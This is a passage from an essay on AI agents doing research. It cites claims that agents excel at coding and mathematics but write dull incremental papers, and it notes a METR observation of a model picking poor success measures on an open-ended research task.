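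Togelius wrote in November that AI agents are now "in some senses, superhuman" at coding and mathematics. *Advice for young researchers* (Togelius, 2026) adds that an agent can turn a research idea into a finished paper, typically a solid but boring one that makes incremental progress on a minor problem. METR's staff had seen a similar problem when Claude Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. Much of that research is programming, which the models have practiced extensively. But no program can score whether a research question was worth asking, so research lacks the first item in the table.
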